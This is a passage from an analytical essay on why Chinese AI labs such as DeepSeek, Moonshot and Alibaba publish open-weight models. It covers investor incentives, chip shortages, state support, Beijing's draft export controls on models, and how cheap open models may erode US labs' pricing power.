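The larger change is that DeepSeek now has outside investors. Xu wrote in January 2026 that it had no outside money and "no business model", and that letting investors in would ruin what made it distinctive. In the first funding round, later that year, Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). The second round, of about 105 billion yuan, brought in China Mobile, China Telecom and affiliates of the phone maker Vivo and the carmaker Geely, among many others,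 according to company records described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

Many of these investors do sell complements. Tencent and the two telephone companies rent out computing, while Vivo and Geely can put models into phones and cars. Tencent supplied about 9.6% of the money for a round that bought 17.3% of DeepSeek, which gave it about 1.7% of the company. With its earlier investment, it probably holds about 4%. It would therefore receive about 4% of what DeepSeek earned by charging more for its models, but it keeps all the profit on any extra cloud computing it sells. An owner in that position might well prefer free models.

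That cannot explain V3, R1 or anything else DeepSeek published before these companies invested. Tencent also didn't need shares to host models that were already free. The investors could give DeepSeek a reason to stay open, but they could also push it to become less open. DeepSeek has been preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, and ordinary shareholders would want profits from the company itself.

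DeepSeek's relationship with Huawei is the reverse, because DeepSeek buys chips and does not sell them. It would therefore like to see the hardware commoditized. Huawei has apparently allocated it 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, and Liang told investors that DeepSeek buys from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry.

### Other reasons for a lab without a cloud

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has offered two explanations for open releases that don't depend on a complement. In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were still closed, he said it would very likely be irrational for a company with a leading model to publish it. "It's the laggards who might do that instead," he added, because a model that can't compete has no value if it stays private. Moonshot later published Kimi K2, and in August 2025 Yang called openness partly a belief and partly a market strategy. He said it helped find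 customers, though it did not improve the underlying model. His example was a start-up that trains a specialised legal assistant on top of K2.

Kotasthane and colleagues present Yang's remarks as part of a strategy of undermining American labs' revenue, but his words support a simpler explanation. In the first interview he says that a lagging lab gives up little by publishing, and in the second that it may gain some business. He doesn't mention harming a rival in either. The hope of finding customers has the usual weakness that the legal start-up can take its finished assistant to any host. For an unknown lab, a small share of those customers may still be worth more than a closed model that nobody buys.

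Another explanation is that American export controls on advanced chips encourage open releases. Training a model takes a fixed number of chips, but serving it takes more as the number of users grows. A company with enough chips to train a model but not to serve it might therefore publish the weights so that others can serve it. Kotasthane and colleagues reject this as the main reason. They argue that Chinese clouds have spare capacity for inference, which can run on older chips. They also point out that Alibaba, which has the most computing power in China, releases the most models, while smaller labs with fewer chips have often tried to keep theirs closed.

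The comparison with Alibaba is weaker than it looks, because Alibaba and a start-up may publish for different reasons. Until August 2026 Alibaba also kept its best models behind a paid service, as one would expect from a company with plenty of chips if the shortage explanation is right. The claim of spare capacity is also doubtful. Kotasthane and colleagues themselves report pressure on Chinese clouds to raise their prices, which would be odd if those clouds had idle machines. Alibaba also increased its capital spending by 60% in the latest quarter, largely to add computing power.

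Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the chip bans and had never been money. A chip shortage would not by itself make a lab want to publish its models, but it reduces the revenue the lab gives up by publishing, because the lab loses no sales when other hosts serve customers it could not have served anyway.

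## China as a whole, and the effect on US labs

DeepSeek and Moonshot sell little besides their models, but other Chinese companies sell many products that work with AI. Some commentators therefore apply the complement reading to China as a whole. They argue that cheap Chinese models raise demand for the robots, devices and energy equipment that Chinese factories make, so the country can gain even if the labs never earn back what they spend.

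Ben Thompson stated this view most directly in July 2026, in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*. "The strategy for China is obvious: commoditize your complements," he wrote. As evidence, he cited a speech that Xi Jinping, China's leader, gave that month at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xi said that AI was "moving from the digital world into the physical world" and called this an opportunity to encourage open source and sharing. Thompson commented that China dominates the physical world, and that widely available models will greatly help its lead in areas such as robotics.

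In his speech, Xi mentioned openness and the physical world together, but he didn't say that free models would sell Chinese machines. He then spoke of upgrading traditional industries, which may only mean getting Chinese factories to use AI. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that openness was the first of four "views" in the speech and that the second was keeping AI secure and controllable. He thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

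A speech in July 2026 also can't explain releases that began in 2023. Thompson suspects that the speech prompted Alibaba to promise, a few days later, to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. The timing is consistent with this, but competition from Kimi K3 could also explain the promise.

### Robots and solar panels as complements

Kotasthane and colleagues extend the argument to energy, using a list of AI's layers from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. They say China's export strengths are in energy and infrastructure, and that China controls over 80% of every stage of solar panel manufacturing. More use of AI means more data centres, which need more electricity.

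Solar panels are a distant complement, though. Closed American models also run on electricity, so a free Chinese model helps panel makers only if it increases total AI use and the extra power is solar. Robots are a closer complement, because a robot needs a model to interpret instructions and plan its movements. A robot maker that starts from free weights avoids the cost of training its own model from scratch. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, built a robot-control system called InternVLA-M1 on a small Qwen model.

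Chinese manufacturers would get cheap models even if the labs offered them only inside China. Releasing them worldwide helps Chinese industry further only if foreigners then buy more Chinese robots, or if foreign developers improve the models. Free weights also help Japanese and German robot makers, but China could still collect much of the gain if it makes a large share of the world's robots, just as Alibaba collects its share of any extra spending on cloud computing.

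The robot example comes from *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. The paper appeared four months before Thompson's article and describes two feedback loops. In the digital loop, labs publish models, developers adapt them, and other labs build on the results. In the physical loop, factories, warehouses and robots use the models and generate data unavailable on the web, and these data improve the next models.

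Luong has good evidence for the digital loop. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face in August 2025, and late that year they made up seven of the ten most downloaded. The most downloaded was a video-captioning model that ByteDance built on one of Alibaba's. The evidence for the physical loop is thinner. At a factory in Guangdong, camera data helped an AI system inspect products, which cut repair rates by 20% and saved over 1 million yuan a year. The example shows that AI can save a factory money, but not that the factory's data reached anyone who develops open models. Luong also cites Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Beijing lab Z.ai, who described China's good data as "fragmented and scattered" and called it a leading bottleneck.

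The physical loop also differs from the benefit Thompson describes, because it would give China better models, whereas a complement strategy would give it more sales of something else. Luong calls it "an open question" whether China's approach is a real preference or "adaptation to necessity".

### Who pays the labs?

A company that gives away a model and sells cloud computing can cover the loss on the model with the profit from the cloud business, but a country can't do this automatically. If Kimi K3 helps a robot maker in Shenzhen sell more robots, Moonshot receives none of the money. The robot maker has little reason to help fund Moonshot, since it can use the model for free. So for the country-level reading to hold, something must make the labs act in the manufacturers' interest.

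One such mechanism is for a manufacturer to develop its own model. Xiaomi, which makes phones, cars and household devices, publishes open-weight models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* lists one of them among the five most used in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Another mechanism is to buy part of an AI company, as affiliates of phone and car companies did with DeepSeek. But in both cases individual companies are supporting their own sales, and no national strategy is needed to explain that.

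The state could also provide the link by paying labs to publish, and it does support them in several ways. Provincial governments offer vouchers covering 20% to 50% of the cost of cloud computing for training, according to Kotasthane and colleagues. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by as much as half, and that Beijing subsidises customers who pay for access to models.

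Almost none of this support depends on whether a lab's models are open. A voucher or cheap electricity cuts the cost of training a closed model as much as an open one, and a subsidy for paid access rewards a lab for selling its model, which it can do without publishing anything. Local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have funded open-source AI specifically, but Luong puts the sums only in the millions. By comparison, DeepSeek's second funding round raised about 105 billion yuan.

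State guidance is harder to measure. China's 2017 AI plan encouraged open-source platforms, and in August 2025 the government made widespread adoption the aim of its "AI+" initiative. Luong observes that the number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, in line with this support. But American developers, without a comparable programme, went from 213 to 622 over the same years. Their growth rate was lower because they started from a much higher base, but they added more models than Chinese developers did.

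In a short opinion article, *Has the AI race shifted*, Shao and Graylin (2026) attribute China's openness to private companies adapting to a shortage of advanced chips, not to "some grand strategy". They cite no company documents for this explanation.

Kotasthane and colleagues take a position in between. They find no evidence that the party or the state had any part in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They think the worldwide response to R1 showed the government how useful open models could be, and that Beijing then amplified a trend it had not started. This fits well with the order of events, since DeepSeek and Alibaba were publishing weights before Premier Li Qiang began presenting China abroad as a champion of open source in the summer of 2025. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* also finds a wide range of actors behind the Chinese models, which makes a single motive less likely. Shao and Graylin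 could be right about how the releases began even if the government now has its own reasons for wanting them to continue.

### Beijing considers restrictions

In July 2026 the same government was discussing whether to limit foreign access to AI models. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the Ministry of Commerce had met leading technology companies about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. That was nine days before Xi's speech. After the speech, the Financial Times reported that the ministry had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) whether and how to limit foreign downloads of model weights, according to *Now it is China that wants to restrict the West’s access* (Il Foglio, 2026).

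On 16 October the government followed with draft rules that would place export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could still use the models through paid interfaces, apps and websites. Open-source exports would get a simplified licence, and the controls would not apply to anything already public. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the government had apparently not issued final rules by early December.

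*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) describes further details from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. According to the account, a large model would exceed the limits if it used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, had more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten for capability. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion, so a new model of either size would exceed the parameter limit. But the account also said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai lab, had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes the proposal as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of models, though it isn't doing so now.

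The draft is evidence against the country-level reading. It would let a Chinese lab freely sell foreigners access to a large model but require permission to give them the weights. A government that wanted to spread free models worldwide in order to sell machines would do the reverse. Luong argues, however, that factories and robots mostly need small, specialised models. Those could remain free, so a weaker version of the reading is still possible.

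Other parts of the draft do look like an attempt to protect the layers where China earns its money. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 12 of the additions are in solar power and that all of them are meant to keep core technology in the country. The commerce ministry's stated reason for the AI controls is national security, including the danger that AI systems could write malicious software on their own. If the final rules do block large open models, that will show that the government ranks security above any sales the models bring, though it may still have cared about those sales.

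Kotasthane and colleagues had expected restrictions to begin only around late 2028. They argued that Beijing would first want a few large companies to dominate the market, foreign customers to depend on Chinese clouds, and American labs to lose most of their pricing power. They compared models to solar panels, whose export China never restricted, because it made money from panels being installed everywhere. The draft came ten weeks after their paper, before any of the three conditions had been met.

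### How much business are US labs losing?

Whatever the motive, free models could hurt the frontier labs. The most quoted evidence comes from OpenRouter, which measures use in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A study of 100 trillion tokens, cited by Kotasthane and colleagues, found that the share of Chinese open models rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in late 2025. Axios reports that by July 2026 the five most used models each week were all Chinese and open-weight.

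OpenRouter's customers probably compare prices more than most buyers do, since they chose to use a marketplace. The figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and everyone who uses ChatGPT as a consumer. They also count tokens rather than money, so a cheap, wordy model can lead the ranking while earning little. But they undercount open models in one way, because they leave out people who run them on their own machines.

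Website visits show nearly the opposite. Luong cites a RAND estimate that American models received 93% of the world's visits to language model websites in August 2025. That December, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek had 451 million. These figures predate Kimi K3 and exclude use by software that calls a model directly, which is mainly what OpenRouter measures. Together, the two sources suggest that Chinese models have gained most among cost-conscious developers and much less among the general public.

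Prices are also hard to compare. In July 2026, Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30. But Kimi reportedly needs significantly more tokens to reach an answer, which Thompson thinks cancels its price advantage. If Kimi generated twice as many output tokens as Sol, its output would cost the same.

DeepSeek's V4 Flash makes a stronger case for the Chinese models, because the comparison is per task, which accounts for wordiness. Shao and Graylin report that it scored one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on an index of ability, and cost 60% less per task even after OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80%. A task that used to cost $1 on Luna would then cost 20 cents, or 8 cents on V4 Flash. OpenAI may have cut the price because of Chinese competition, but it may also have found cheaper ways to run the model or wanted to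 win customers from Anthropic.

### Thompson's three suppliers

In Stratechery, Thompson argues that the frontier labs can do well even if AI becomes a commodity. Free weights save a company the fixed cost of developing a model but not the cost of running it, so the supplier with the lowest running costs has the advantage.

He imagines three suppliers that can each make 10 units of the same product. Supplier A's cost is 10 a unit, B's is 15 and C's is 20. Buyers want 25 units at a price of 20, so they need some of C's output, and the price can't fall below C's cost. A then earns 10 on each unit and B earns 5. C sells only 5 units, makes nothing on them, and eventually goes bankrupt if it has debts or research to pay for.

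The example also shows how a new competitor could hurt A. Suppose a fourth supplier can make 10 units for 12 each, and buyers want no more than 30 units at a price of 15. Buyers then no longer need C, so the price falls to B's cost of 15.

| Supplier | Cost per unit | Total profit at a price of 20 | Total profit at a price of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| New supplier | 12 | (not yet in the market) | 30 |
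| B | 15 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 0 | Sells nothing |

A is still the most profitable supplier, as Thompson says the most efficient one will be, but its profit has halved. If A is a frontier lab, it has to pay for its next model out of that profit. Kotasthane and colleagues expect open models to hurt frontier labs in this way. A free model that is good enough for most work limits what the labs can charge, which leaves them less money for research and makes it harder to stay ahead. An investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, with the remaining 5% perhaps going to OpenAI or Anthropic.

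Thompson answers that OpenAI and Anthropic are probably supplier A, because they reach each level of ability months before anyone else and can use their best models to make the older ones cheaper to run. He expects demand for running models to grow much faster than training costs, so the labs could still fund research by selling far more at lower prices. He also notes that customers tend to stay with the coding tool they first learn, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

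The claim about costs is the weakest of these, since Thompson offers it as a likelihood and gives no figures. He believes Chinese models only look cheaper because the American labs, short of computing power, charge far more than they would if they could serve everyone. This would explain why both kinds of lab are thriving now. It also means revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic is a poor test of the damage so far. While demand exceeds supply, a lab can lose some customers to Kimi and still sell all its capacity, and a slowdown in its sales could come from a lack of chips. The effect of Chinese models on prices should be clearer once the shortage ends.

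### The dumping charge

Some American commentators accuse China of dumping cheap models on the United States to drive US labs out of business. Shao and Graylin report this charge and reject it. Under trade law, it is hard to argue that the weights themselves are being dumped. They are free in China too, so the export price is no lower than the home price, and each additional download costs the developer almost nothing.

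The charge makes more sense for paid access, where every answer costs the lab money. Supporting it would require knowing what a lab such as Moonshot spends on chips, electricity and staff to serve a million tokens, whether its price covers that, and how its prices for Chinese and foreign customers compare. The available evidence is mixed. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, describes the profitability of China's AI industry as weak because publishing open models relies largely on future revenue. That suggests prices don't cover the full cost of development, which is common in young industries, but they may still cover the cost of running the models. DeepSeek's figures from early 2025 showed a large profit on running its models. In July 2026 Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had so many customers for K3, a step that a company selling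 below cost to win market share would be reluctant to take.

American hosting companies offer a better test of the Chinese labs' low prices than the labs' own accounts. Companies such as Fireworks run open models for paying customers and have no reason to lose money for China's benefit. If they can charge about as little as the Chinese labs and still make a profit, the low prices reflect the real cost of running the models. If they can't, subsidies for power and computing become a more likely explanation.

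Driving out rivals is also profitable only if the survivor can raise prices afterwards. Open weights make this difficult because anyone can keep hosting the copies already published. A lab would have to keep its newer models closed and hope customers found it too costly to switch. Kotasthane and colleagues think Alibaba could eventually do this by moving customers who depend on its cloud from free downloads to paid access. Evidence of such a plan, together with prices below the cost of serving, would make the charge much stronger.
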